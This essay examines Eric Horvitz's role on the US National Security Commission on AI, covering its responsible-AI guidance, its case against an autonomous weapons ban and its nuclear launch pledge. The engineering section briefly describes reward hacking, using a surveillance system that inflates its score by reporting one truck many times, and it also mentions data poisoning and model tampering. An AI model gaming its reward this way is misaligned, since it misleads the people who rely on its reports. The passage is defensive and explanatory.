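# Eric Horvitz on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2021

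## The commission and Horvitz's work on it

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary US federal body that advised Congress and the President on AI from 2018 to October 2021. Congress created it through the defense act for fiscal 2019, one of the yearly laws that set military policy, and asked it to consider how the country could advance AI and related technologies to meet its national security and defense needs. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, its mandate covered research funding, competition with other countries, the workforce, data standards, ethics and the risks of military use. The commission could draft laws and executive orders, but only Congress and the executive branch could adopt them.

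According to NSCAI's list of members, leaders of six congressional committees nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, two per committee, and the secretaries of defense and commerce nominated the other three. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Mac Thornberry, then the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had nominated him. The vice chair was Robert Work, who had been deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, had nominated him. The other members included the heads of Oracle and Amazon Web Services, several AI scientists and several former officials.

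The commission began work in the spring of 2019. It sent Congress an initial report that July and an interim report in November, then issued recommendations through 2020 so that lawmakers would not have to wait for the final report. Congress wrote some of them into the next defense act. The 16-chapter final report followed on 1 March 2021, and the commissioners spent their remaining months pressing the government to carry it out.

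Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, appointed Eric Horvitz to the commission. Edwards (2018), in *Eric Schmidt, Eric Horvitz Named to Artificial Intelligence Commission*, described him as a technical fellow at Microsoft and director of its research labs. He also chaired the board of the Partnership on AI, which he had helped found, and had been president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society in the United States. By the time of the final report he was Microsoft's first chief scientific officer, according to the *Commissioner Bios* in its appendix. At Microsoft he worked on the Aether committee, which dealt with the ethics and effects of AI in the company's engineering and research.

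### Working Group 1 and the seventh research area

A lawsuit by a privacy group later forced the release of some of Horvitz's commission emails. They run from April to September 2019, and the first ones deal with paperwork (NSCAI, 2019). Horvitz had given up his security clearance more than a year earlier because he had no business need for it. A week before the plenary (a meeting of all the commissioners) on 20 May, the executive director, Yll Bajraktari, sent him an email with the subject line "Urgent". On the day of the plenary, Horvitz was still "one of the folks waiting on the security clearance" and was asking where to meet the others for lunch. He probably missed a classified session that morning.

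The commission had divided its members into four working groups. Horvitz sat with Schmidt and Andrew Moore, the head of AI at Google Cloud, on Working Group 1, which studied how the United States could keep its lead in AI research. Working Group 2 dealt with national security applications, and the commission assigned it the question of lethal autonomous weapons at the May plenary, according to meeting notes that NSCAI (2020) released. Its members were Safra Catz, Steve Chien, Ken Ford, Andy Jassy and Katharina McFarland, so Horvitz was not on the group responsible for weapons, at least in 2019.

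Staff of Working Group 1 planned briefings for its first meeting, on 8 May, on research trends in the United States, China and Europe, a 20-year research roadmap from American academics, and where the Defense Department spent its AI research money. The second meeting, on 28 June, covered government investment in research, and the group began a ranked list of areas that deserved more of it. Staff wrote up six areas. On 10 July Horvitz sent back edits and expansions to all six and apologized for missing the next day's plenary because he was due at a Microsoft advisory board meeting in Cambridge, England. On 11 July he proposed a seventh area and attached sample directions and papers, which he called "intriguing areas for competition".

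Moore copied the six areas into a shared spreadsheet, praised Horvitz's "excellent descriptions" and invited changes. Horvitz asked about adding "Area 7". Moore was willing but wanted guidance from Bajraktari, and Horvitz then raised the matter with Schmidt and Work as well. Six weeks later Bajraktari told him that staff had been unable to add his input because the file was locked, and promised to add it once somebody unlocked it. The emails don't show whether that happened. Before releasing them, the commission blacked out all seven areas and Horvitz's comments on them under the exemption for internal deliberations, so nobody outside the commission can tell what the seventh area was.

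That summer, staff also asked Horvitz to advise a special project on data for AI, and he asked for an hour with them to think about its goals. In August, when staff were planning a visit to Microsoft, he offered them a session on AI research and "the responsible fielding of AI technologies", including Aether's work. This offer is the earliest reference in the emails to responsible fielding, the subject of his main contribution.

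### The Key Considerations

In 2019 ethics was one of three special projects that ran alongside the working groups. A year later it had equal standing with the commission's other areas of work. NSCAI's *Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2020) listed six "lines of effort", the sixth of which was Ethics and Responsible AI. The chair of each was to present its recommendations at a public plenary on 20 July 2020.

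Horvitz has twice identified himself as the leader of the ethics work. The foreword to *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) says he "chaired the line of effort on ethics and responsible AI" and lists its other members as Jason Matheny, Mignon Clyburn and José-Marie Griffiths. He also told a reporter that he had led the commission's work on "Trustworthy and Ethical AI" (WIRED, *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security*, 2021). The commission's notice names no chairs, and the guidance's presence on his personal website doesn't show who directed it. Still, there is little reason to doubt the foreword, since the three fellow commissioners it names could easily have contradicted it.

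This line of effort produced the Key Considerations, a set of recommended practices for building and using AI responsibly. Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020) reported that the commissioners unanimously approved all 35 recommendations before them at the July plenary, including the ethics framework. In NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the commission reasoned that agencies already had broadly agreed principles for AI but lacked practical guidance for applying them. The Defense Department, for instance, had promised in February 2020 to take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", but that statement does not tell engineers which steps to take.

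NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) was meant for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the departments of Homeland Security, Energy, State, and Health and Human Services. Its five parts cover values, engineering, performance, human-AI interaction and accountability, and it applies to systems that agencies buy as well as those they build. Outsiders contributed to later revisions through comments to the commission, including the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), which drew on a public workshop.

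The part on values begins with the Constitution, human rights treaties and the law of armed conflict. It also counts Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, among the existing expressions of American values, so the authors took that policy as given. They advise deciding in advance which outcomes a system must never produce, and writing down the value judgments that engineers make when they tune it. In the signed 2021 version, Horvitz and colleagues illustrate these judgments with a medical system that estimates each patient's probability of illness and recommends treatment above some threshold. The system may miss a patient who is ill (a false negative) or recommend a costly and perhaps dangerous treatment for one who is healthy (a false positive).

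To illustrate the trade-off, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and the hospital lowers its threshold for treatment from a 20% probability of illness to 5%.

| | Treat above 20% | Treat above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients treated | 80 | 95 |
| Ill patients missed (false negatives) | 20 | 5 |
| Healthy patients treated (false positives) | 45 | 180 |
| Healthy patients left alone | 855 | 720 |

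The lower threshold catches 15 illnesses that would otherwise be missed and exposes 135 healthy patients to needless treatment, or nine for each illness caught. It is the better setting only if a missed illness is more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, which engineering cannot settle. A better model, trained on more data, would reduce both kinds of error, but somebody would still have to decide how much the improvement is worth. Horvitz and colleagues conclude that such settings require "someone or some organization to make a call about the trade", and they want that decision recorded and periodically reviewed by suitable experts. The same applies to systems that pursue several goals at once, such as a self-driving vehicle that has to weigh speed against safety, where choosing how much weight to give each goal is a policy decision.

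Horvitz's own research is easiest to recognize in this passage. He had worked for decades on decisions under uncertainty, and the 2021 version cites his 1997 paper with Adam Seiver on time-critical action and his 2016 talk on AI safety. The citing paper has four authors, so he may not have drafted these pages himself.

In the engineering part, the commission explains how machine learning fails. An attacker might contaminate the training data, recover secret information by querying a model, or tamper with a model while an agency is downloading it. The commission also describes four failures that happen without an attacker.

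- **Reward hacking** occurs when the reward that programmers wrote down differs from the result they wanted, and the system collects the reward without delivering the result. If a surveillance program earns a point for every vehicle it reports, it can raise its score by reporting the same truck forty times.
- **Distributional shift** is a change between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use. An image recognizer that did well on photographs of desert may fail over snow.
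- **Badly specified objectives** leave out something that people care about. The commission's comparison is with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water exactly as ordered and floods the house. The overlap with reward hacking is considerable, and the commission draws no sharp line between the two.
- **Unexpected interactions** need no faulty part. Two systems can each pass their tests and then fail together, and the second system may belong to another service, an ally or an adversary.

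To guard against all of these, the commission recommends red teaming, in which a dedicated group tries to make the system fail before an enemy or an accident does. It also wants records of the training data, the algorithms, the test results and the connections between systems. It says teams should ask early in the design whether AI suits the job.

The part on performance covers testing and evaluation. Its most useful advice follows from the problem of interactions: agencies should test the whole system, including the people who use it, as well as its parts. A model that is right, say, 95% of the time may do little good if its operator ignores it, or some harm if its operator never questions it. The commission also asks agencies to keep monitoring systems in use and to test them again for each new setting, since good results in one place may not carry over to another. It suggests talks with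 strategic competitors about common standards for safety testing, to reduce the risk that a malfunction escalates into a conflict. The advice is weakest on measurement, because the commission tells agencies to test against suitable metrics but concedes a page later that "significant work is needed" to establish what those metrics should be.

The commission wants agencies to assign each human task to a named person and to define when an AI system hands control to a human and when it takes control back. Displays should show how confident the system is and warn the operator when conditions differ from those it was trained on. The order in which a screen presents information also matters, because it can lead intelligence analysts to favor evidence that supports their existing beliefs.

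In a warning that bears directly on weapons, the commission cautions designers against "unjustified reliance on humans in the loop as failsafe mechanisms". A human in the loop is a person who must approve each action before it happens, which for a weapon means each attack. The commission also warns against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. An operator with three seconds and no other information may approve nearly everything. On this view, requiring human approval does not by itself make a system safe, and it is fair to ask defenders of such a requirement what information the human will have.

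In the document's one worked case about a weapon, in the part on accountability, a soldier uses an AI-enabled weapon and the result violates the law of war. The commission holds that an investigating body or military tribunal should be able to reconstruct what happened from audit trails, the automatic records of what the system detected, recommended and did. Without such records and policies that require them, it considers proper accountability "elusive, if not impossible". It admits that the records will make systems more expensive. It also says agencies should document who answers for each part of a system, give staff a way to report irresponsible uses, and let people whom a system has harmed file grievances. The commission acknowledges that no external body existed to oversee AI in national security specifically, and it leaves open how to fill the gap.

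The practices in the Key Considerations are sound and more specific than the principles that came before them, but they mainly cover how to build and check a system once someone has decided to have it. Horvitz and colleagues describe them as "a floor, rather than a ceiling", yet the commission left agencies free to shape their own policies, set no maximum error rate for any use, and ruled out no class of system. Even if an agency had adopted the guidance and followed it faithfully, it could still have fielded a system that many people would object to, provided that it had documented its reasons.

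The ideas still strongly influenced the final report. According to Horvitz and colleagues, they were "instrumental" in chapter 7, on justified confidence in AI systems, and chapter 8, on privacy and civil liberties, and the commission printed an updated version as an appendix.

### Public remarks and the final vote

Horvitz also spoke in open session about the use of AI to manipulate people. In October 2020 commission staff proposed an "offensive approach" to hostile disinformation, with a new center of intelligence analysts to detect it. Schmidt, the chairman, thought the plan necessary and probably insufficient. Nextgov's *National Security AI Commission at Odds Over U.S. Response to Malign AI* (2020) paraphrases Horvitz as agreeing with Schmidt and adding that AI might be widening the scope of psychological operations, which he called one of the key issues of our time. Moore doubted that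 the commission knew how to attack the problem, McFarland pointed out that nobody had defined "malign AI", and the members voted to remove the topic from that quarter's report. Horvitz was on the more interventionist side of this question.

The commission scheduled a two-day plenary from 25 January 2021 to review the draft final report (Federal Register, 2021) and held the deciding vote on 1 March. The commission's announcement, carried by Datanami (2021), called the vote unanimous, and Horvitz and colleagues likewise state that all 15 commissioners approved the report. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* adds that Horvitz and Moore abstained from chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. These accounts are compatible if the members approved the report as a whole and the two men abstained only on those chapters.

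Chapter 2 covers the technical foundations of future defense, and chapter 11 covers the funding and infrastructure of AI research. A large cloud company has an obvious commercial interest in both. Horvitz did not abstain on chapter 4, which covers autonomous weapons, so he shares responsibility for its conclusions, though we cannot tell from his vote alone how he would have worded them.

Horvitz did not testify at the first opportunity to explain the commission's recommendations to Congress, a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 12 March 2021. The witnesses at the hearing, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), were Schmidt, Work, Clyburn and Gilman Louie, a technology investor. Only Clyburn came from the ethics line of effort.

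## Autonomous weapons: why the commission opposed a ban

In chapter 4 of its final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission defended the use of autonomous weapon systems and advised against a treaty banning them. An autonomous weapon system is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The commission reached four judgments:

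1. Armed forces can use properly designed and tested AI-enabled and autonomous weapons lawfully, provided that a human commander or operator authorizes their use.
2. The Defense Department's existing procedures can ensure that American weapons of this kind are safe and reliable and that troops use them lawfully.
3. There is little evidence that US competitors have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The commission does not support a global ban.

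An AI-enabled weapon uses AI for some function but may still leave every choice of target to a person. The commission almost always mentions AI-enabled and autonomous weapons together, although some of its arguments are much stronger for AI-enabled ones.

The commission had leaned against a ban from early on. In its interim report of November 2019, it claimed an "ethical imperative" to speed up the fielding of safe AI that could make warfare more discriminating, and worried that debate would "paralyze AI development". Breaking Defense's *DoD Should Consider Truly Autonomous Weapons* noted that the interim report never used the phrase "human in the loop" and mentioned the Pentagon's autonomy policy, Directive 3000.09, only in a footnote. By 2021 the directive had become central to the commission's case.

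### Human control, step by step

The first judgment rests on three requirements of international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. Distinction requires armed forces to tell civilians from combatants, and the commission expected better target recognition to help them do it. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The commission left that decision to a human commander, whose instructions the weapon would carry out. Accountability requires a person to answer for what the weapon does.

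The commission reasoned that once a human authorizes an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can complete the later steps by itself and the human remains accountable. For example, if a commander sends a drone to destroy six missile launchers, the drone may search for them, identify them, choose which to attack first and fire without further approval. With a human in the loop, it would need separate approval for each of the six strikes.

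How much of a mission a weapon may carry out unattended depends on how predictable the weapon and its effects are, how serious the threat is and how much time there is to act. The commission contrasted a weapon that stays in a city for a long time with an equivalent weapon on a similarly long mission underwater or in space. The weapon in the city may need frequent new authorizations because its surroundings change quickly. For example, a school bus may now be next to a launcher that stood in an empty lot half an hour earlier. Underwater or in space, there are fewer people and fewer surprises, so the weapon may need less attention. Where feasible and necessary, the commission wanted designers to build in points at which the mission stops until a human has reviewed the system's status and authorized its next actions.

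The table applies this to a six-hour mission with six targets. The intervals are invented, since the commission gave none.

| | Human approvals | Attacks that could happen without their own approval |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | 6, one per attack | 0 |
| Commission's approach in a city, with a check every 30 minutes | 12, including launch | Up to 6 |
| Commission's approach underwater, with approval at launch only | 1 | Up to 6 |

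The city mission has twice as many approvals as the mission with a human in the loop, yet all six attacks could happen between checks. Frequent checks keep the commander's information current but don't guarantee that anyone considers a particular attack before it happens.

The commission called a rule requiring human authorization for every step "neither realistic nor desirable". It feared that such a rule would push commanders toward unguided weapons, which are less precise and do more damage to bystanders. This is a fair objection to requiring approval for every step, but a weaker answer to the much smaller demand that a human approve every attack.

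The sharpest criticism of this model of control is that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons*, a March 2021 reply in Just Security that sets out the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose a specific target, and so doesn't know exactly where or when it will strike or whom it will kill. If the weapon has learned what to target, even its developers may be unable to explain its choices. The law expects people to make judgments about particular attacks, which is hard when they don't know the time, place or victims. The article credits the commission with recognizing that tighter control is needed in cities. It calls for strict limits on the types of weapon and the situations in which they are used, and for a human who can supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off.

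Militaries already accept some of this uncertainty. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 rewrite of the directive, described a missile that a pilot fires at a suspected enemy radar. After flying some distance, the missile turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody controls it after launch, and the radar may be on a school roof. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends autonomous weapons on legal grounds, arguing that critics misunderstand the duty of distinction, define the weapons too broadly and ignore how militaries develop and use them.

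The two sides may have different weapons in mind. A commander can predict fairly well what a missile that homes in on radar signals for a few minutes will do, but can predict much less about a drone that spends hours searching a city for people. The commission recognized this difference but addressed it only with advice. It set no minimum number of checks and did not rule out autonomous attacks in any setting.

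### Work's "moral imperative"

Robert Work, the vice chair, made the humanitarian case at the public meeting in January 2021. He argued that autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes than people do in battle and so reduce casualties from misidentified targets, and he called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis" (Dastin and Dave, 2021, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*).

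The evidence for this is in an endnote to chapter 4, which cites a 2018 study by Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organization. According to the study, about half of the incidents in which US forces caused civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan resulted from target misidentification. The figure shows that people often make this mistake and have plenty of room to improve, but it doesn't compare them with machines.

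It also covers only one way the technology could change the number of casualties. Suppose a force causes 100 such incidents, 50 of them through misidentification, and a new system halves those 50, bringing the total down to 75. If commanders then attack a third more often because attacks are cheaper and safer for their own troops, the total returns to 100.

A bigger difficulty is that better target recognition doesn't require an autonomous weapon. The same software could warn an operator that the man on the screen is carrying a tripod and let the operator decide. Just Security wrote that none of the ICRC's proposed limits would stop countries from using AI to support human decisions. It also applied Work's phrase to the opposite conclusion, suggesting that morality may require ruling out autonomous weapons aimed directly at people.

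Work was right that the hypothesis deserves testing, and "at least pursue" is modest wording. But his argument counts against a ban only if removing the human saves more lives than helping the human would, and the Afghan figure doesn't support that claim.

The commission's better reason for removing the human operator is speed. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) warned that even the best operator could not defend against many machines making thousands of maneuvers per second. This is a good argument for automatic defenses against incoming missiles, but it does little to justify weapons that search for human targets.

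### American procedures and foreign ones

The commission relied heavily on Directive 3000.09 for its second judgment. The directive, first issued in 2012, requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." This is less strict than requiring a human in the loop, because the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon when development begins and again before the military fields it, and the weapon must be tested again if its operating state changes. The commission also pointed to the legal review of every new weapon, a standing Pentagon group on the law of war, and the lawyers who advise commanders in the field.

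These are real safeguards, but the commission said more about the procedures' existence than their results. It wrote, for example, that the ICRC had "lauded the strength and transparency" of the American review system. The passage it quoted, from a 2006 ICRC guide, only lists the United States among eight countries that had such reviews and had made the rules behind them available. The guide is also six years older than the directive. The mistaken attacks in Afghanistan happened in a military that already had lawyers and legal reviews, so the commission's own endnote is a reason for some caution about its second judgment.

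*LAWS Need Laws* (2025) finds that the directive addresses the legal principle of distinction only in a limited way, through safety features, testing against unintended attacks and a review that includes a legal component.

On the third judgment, the commission noted that Russia and China had published nothing like the directive and that their processes were "secret, if they exist at all". It added that Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots into combat in Syria. As an example of China's exports, it cited the Blowfish A3, a drone that the Chinese manufacturer Ziyan advertised as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. Advertising is weak evidence of how the Chinese military would use such a drone, and secrecy makes it hard to know what rules exist, so "little evidence" is a fair description. The commission's stronger claim, that the two countries "likely" lack equivalent procedures,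 is plausible but based mostly on the fact that neither has published any.

### The case against a treaty

The commission gave three reasons for opposing a global ban. The first was the difficulty of defining an autonomous weapon. States had been discussing these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms, but had not agreed on a definition. The commission doubted that anyone could write one that was clear and did not overly constrain existing American capabilities.

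The second half of that test matters more than the first. According to Just Security, the United States and the ICRC both generally understand autonomous weapons as those that select and strike targets without human intervention, and the commission itself praised the directive for providing "important definitions". Governments can describe the category well enough to regulate it at home, but they disagree about which weapons it should cover. Horowitz's example of a radar-seeking missile, which he classed as semi-autonomous, shows why. This disagreement is a serious obstacle, but negotiators could resolve some of it by listing exemptions.

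Verification is harder because two drones may look identical even if only one waits for human approval, and a software update could turn one into the other. The commission argued that inspectors would need access to a weapon's code at short notice, which states would refuse for fear of exposing their systems. It wanted the Defense and Energy departments to look for a verification method that states would accept. Weapons might, for instance, keep tamper-evident records of their operation that foreign inspectors could spot-check when they suspected a violation.

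Critics have no ready way to verify a ban either, but they can reply that some commitments are useful without inspection. The ICRC had called since 2015 for internationally agreed limits, which could be new rules, policy standards or best practices. Just Security argued that these would build confidence in a shared reading of the law. The commission accepted similar reasoning when it recommended a pledge on nuclear launch decisions while admitting that nobody could verify it.

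Finally, the commission expected that promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mainly restrain countries that obey the law. It might also divide the United States from allies who joined and make it harder for their forces to fight together. The commission stated that no ally with a mutual defense agreement had supported a ban as of March 2021. That seems to overlook Latin America. Dastin and Dave reported that campaigners listed Brazil among 30 countries that wanted a ban, and Brazil and the United States both belong to the Rio Treaty, a 1947 mutual defense pact.

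Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, told Reuters that the commission's focus on competing with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races". The commission agreed in part, predicting that competition could push states to field untested systems and to favor designs that react faster, leaving less time for human oversight. But it thought the race would continue even if the United States held back, whereas Wareham thought American investment encouraged it. Neither offered much direct evidence on whether American restraint would change what rivals do.

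The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for limits on weapons, had more influence on the narrower question of how to prevent escalation. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, saw a "distinct Cold War character" in the draft report and contrasted its confidence about legal compliance with warnings that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to follow the law. But he also described a November 2020 meeting, organized by the association, between arms control experts and commission representatives. The experts asked for automated "tripwires" that would prevent escalation unless a human approved it, and for talks with Russia and China about the risks. Their recommendations did not require the United States to give up any weapon, and Klare reported that the commission adopted all of them in one form or another.

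The commission said its opposition to a ban did not rule out other agreements on strategic risks, or future regulation of specific types of technology "when such an agreement could be verifiable". A limit on something inspectors can see or count would meet this condition more easily than a rule about software.

### Horvitz's signature in 2015

Six years before the commission's final report, Horvitz signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The letter warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable". The signatory list reproduced in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* (2015) includes him as managing director of Microsoft Research, and Business Insider India's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and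 over 1,000 AI researchers co-signed* (2015) also named him.

The letter's signatories thought the world could still prevent an arms race, and they cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons as successes. In chapter 4, however, the commission took the competition as a given and doubted that a treaty on autonomous weapons could work.

But the two documents do not flatly contradict each other. The letter's ban would exempt defensive weapons and any weapon under "meaningful human control", a phrase the letter did not define. Someone who believes that a commander's authorization provides such control could support both documents. The commission also rejected a ban partly for practical reasons, and only "currently". Still, it did not propose the narrower ban that Horvitz had endorsed, and he did not abstain from the chapter.

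His recorded remarks don't show how he reconciled the two. Dastin and Dave wrote that "a member from Microsoft" warned the January 2021 meeting about pressure to build machines that react quickly, which could escalate conflicts. They didn't name the member, but Horvitz was the only commissioner from Microsoft. The warning fits the worry about arms races in the letter and the commission's worry about escalation equally well. In June 2021 he discussed the commission on a podcast, TWIML AI's *AI and Society*, whose notes list "the challenging area of AI and autonomous weapons" as a subject but don't give his view. He may have changed his mind about a ban, or he may have accepted the chapter as part of a report he otherwise supported.

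### The judgments after 2021

The Defense Department revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023 but kept its central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment." The directive was still in force in mid-2026, and the standard still lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) called for an update because people still could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. The commission's complaint about definitions remains valid, though it now applies to the American rules as well.

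Some senators want to put more of those rules into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft fiscal 2027 defense act that would codify the directive's review process and spell out what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or shut it down, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The text largely follows a bill from senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and also draws on proposals by Mark Kelly. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly's provision aims to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

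The draft is firmer than the commission's approach in one respect, which is its requirement that someone be able to stop the weapon. A weapon that is out of contact underwater, which the commission was willing to leave largely alone, might not meet that requirement. The committee agreed with the commission in other ways, largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons and urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include robust safeguards in the act.

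The second judgment looks most vulnerable on testing. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that these systems work in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association noted that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Meanwhile, the military is expanding its use of autonomy. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Procedures that were adequate for a few systems in 2021 may not be enough if there are many more systems and fewer testers.

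Governments at the UN talks agreed on 21 November 2026 to work on new rules within two years but left open whether these would be legally binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) also described a majority in favor of a binding agreement and reluctance among the countries that have the technology. The convention works by consensus, so a few objectors were enough to prevent a commitment to binding rules.

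This outcome supports the commission's doubts that a treaty was achievable, although American opposition, which the commission had recommended, was one of the causes. It fits less well with the prediction of empty promises. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying the Guardian, described an all-night session that failed to overcome Russia's resistance. A government that expected to sign a treaty and ignore it without consequences would have had little reason to resist so hard. Belgium, a NATO ally of the United States, was among the seven countries leading the push for a binding treaty, so the split among allies that the commission feared has begun even without a treaty.

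## Nuclear launch: keeping the decision with humans

The commission opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons, but in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* it recommended that the United States clearly and publicly affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It wanted the Defense Department to include this statement in its next Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy. It also wanted the government to press Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states for similar statements. If neither Russia nor China agreed, the commission wanted an international campaign to condemn them.

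American policy already required the president's explicit authorization for any use of nuclear weapons, so the affirmation would not have changed it. The commission still expected the affirmation to reduce rivals' fear of a surprise attack launched by a machine and to encourage them to make the same promise.

Outside experts supported the idea at a panel held by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, four days after the final report appeared. In CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls the recommendation "an absolute no brainer", and Paul Scharre describes such a pledge as a bare minimum. Scharre and another panelist, Michael Horowitz, had consulted for the commission, so their support is less surprising.

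### What the president would see

The pledge covers only the authorization. In an endnote, the commission accepted that AI "should assist" with early warning, launch detection and sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors so that they can be checked against each other. The commission hoped this would eliminate some false alarms.

That is possible, but it depends on how the software combines the data. Suppose a satellite and a radar each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will be wrong on the same day about once in 2,700 years, so requiring them to agree is much safer. But if the fusion software has learned to treat a radar that detects nothing as one that is slow to report, the satellite's false alarms pass through unchecked. A false warning then reaches the president about every three years, labeled as the combined result of two sensors.

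The president would still make the decision, and the country would literally have kept its pledge. But a president with a few minutes and no independent source of information may have little real control over the outcome. The commission did not apply the Key Considerations' warning about humans in the loop to its nuclear recommendation. The commission's documents, the released emails and press accounts of its meetings contain no known statement by Horvitz about nuclear launch, and chapter 4 credits no individual commissioner with the idea.

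AI could also help the president. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that faster processing of satellite and radar data could give leaders more time. *When the world's at stake*, from War on the Rocks, puts more emphasis on the dangers of hidden errors and of machines that work faster than people can supervise them, which can raise the risk of escalation even with a human in the loop. It proposes that states set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. This limit would cover the sensors and software as well as the final decision, which is an advantage over the commission's pledge. The probability would be hard to measure because no country has ever launched a nuclear weapon by accident, so any estimate would rely heavily on models.

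### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

The commission admitted that nobody could verify the pledges. It argued that they could still be stabilizing because they respond to "a classic prisoner's dilemma": countries have less reason to automate nuclear launch if they are confident that others are not doing so.

The argument depends on what a country gains by automating alone. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and higher numbers are better for the country making the choice.

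| | Other side refrains | Other side automates |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 3 | 0 |
| Automate, if doing so alone pays 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Automate, if doing so alone pays 2 | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other side refrains. Refraining is then worth 3*p* on average. If automating while the other side refrains is worth 4, automating is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average, which is always 1 more than refraining. The situation is then a prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not help, because a country certain that the other side will refrain still does best by automating.

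If automating alone has a payoff of 2, the expected payoff from automating is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Refraining is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above 50%. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A pledge can matter a great deal here, because raising *p* from 40% to 70% changes the better choice from automating (1.4 versus 1.2) to refraining (2.1 versus 1.7).

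The commission's idea was reasonable, but the commission gave it the wrong name, since its reasoning fits the assurance game. The payoff of 2 is also plausible for a country that is sure it could retaliate after an attack, because such a country gains little from an automatic launch system and might start a nuclear war by mistake. Horowitz made a similar point on the CNAS panel, asking why the United States would take the risk when it trusts its ability to strike back.

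Automation might be worth 4 to a country without that confidence, if its leaders fear that a first strike would kill them and destroy their missiles before anyone could order a reply. The commission cited public reports that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorization. Such a system is usually meant to guarantee retaliation if the leadership is dead, and an American promise about who authorizes American launches does little to remove the fear of a first strike. AI may even make that fear worse. FAS warns that better tracking of other countries' nuclear forces could make those countries doubt that their forces would survive an attack.

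The commission recognized part of the problem. In another endnote, it conceded that some leaders might trust machines more than people to carry out launch orders, and that a political agreement was unlikely to change this. It also reported that Chinese representatives in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that China would make an equivalent commitment.

Even in an assurance game, a country that plans to automate gets 2 instead of 1 if the other side refrains, so it has a reason to make the pledge and then break it. The pledge is good evidence of a country's intentions only if breaking it would have consequences for that country. Putting the pledge in official doctrine probably helps a little, because the officers and engineers who built a forbidden system would know that it contradicted their government's public position, and one of them might reveal it. China's hesitation also suggests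 that it expected the pledge to have consequences.

### Why verification mattered for one promise and not the other

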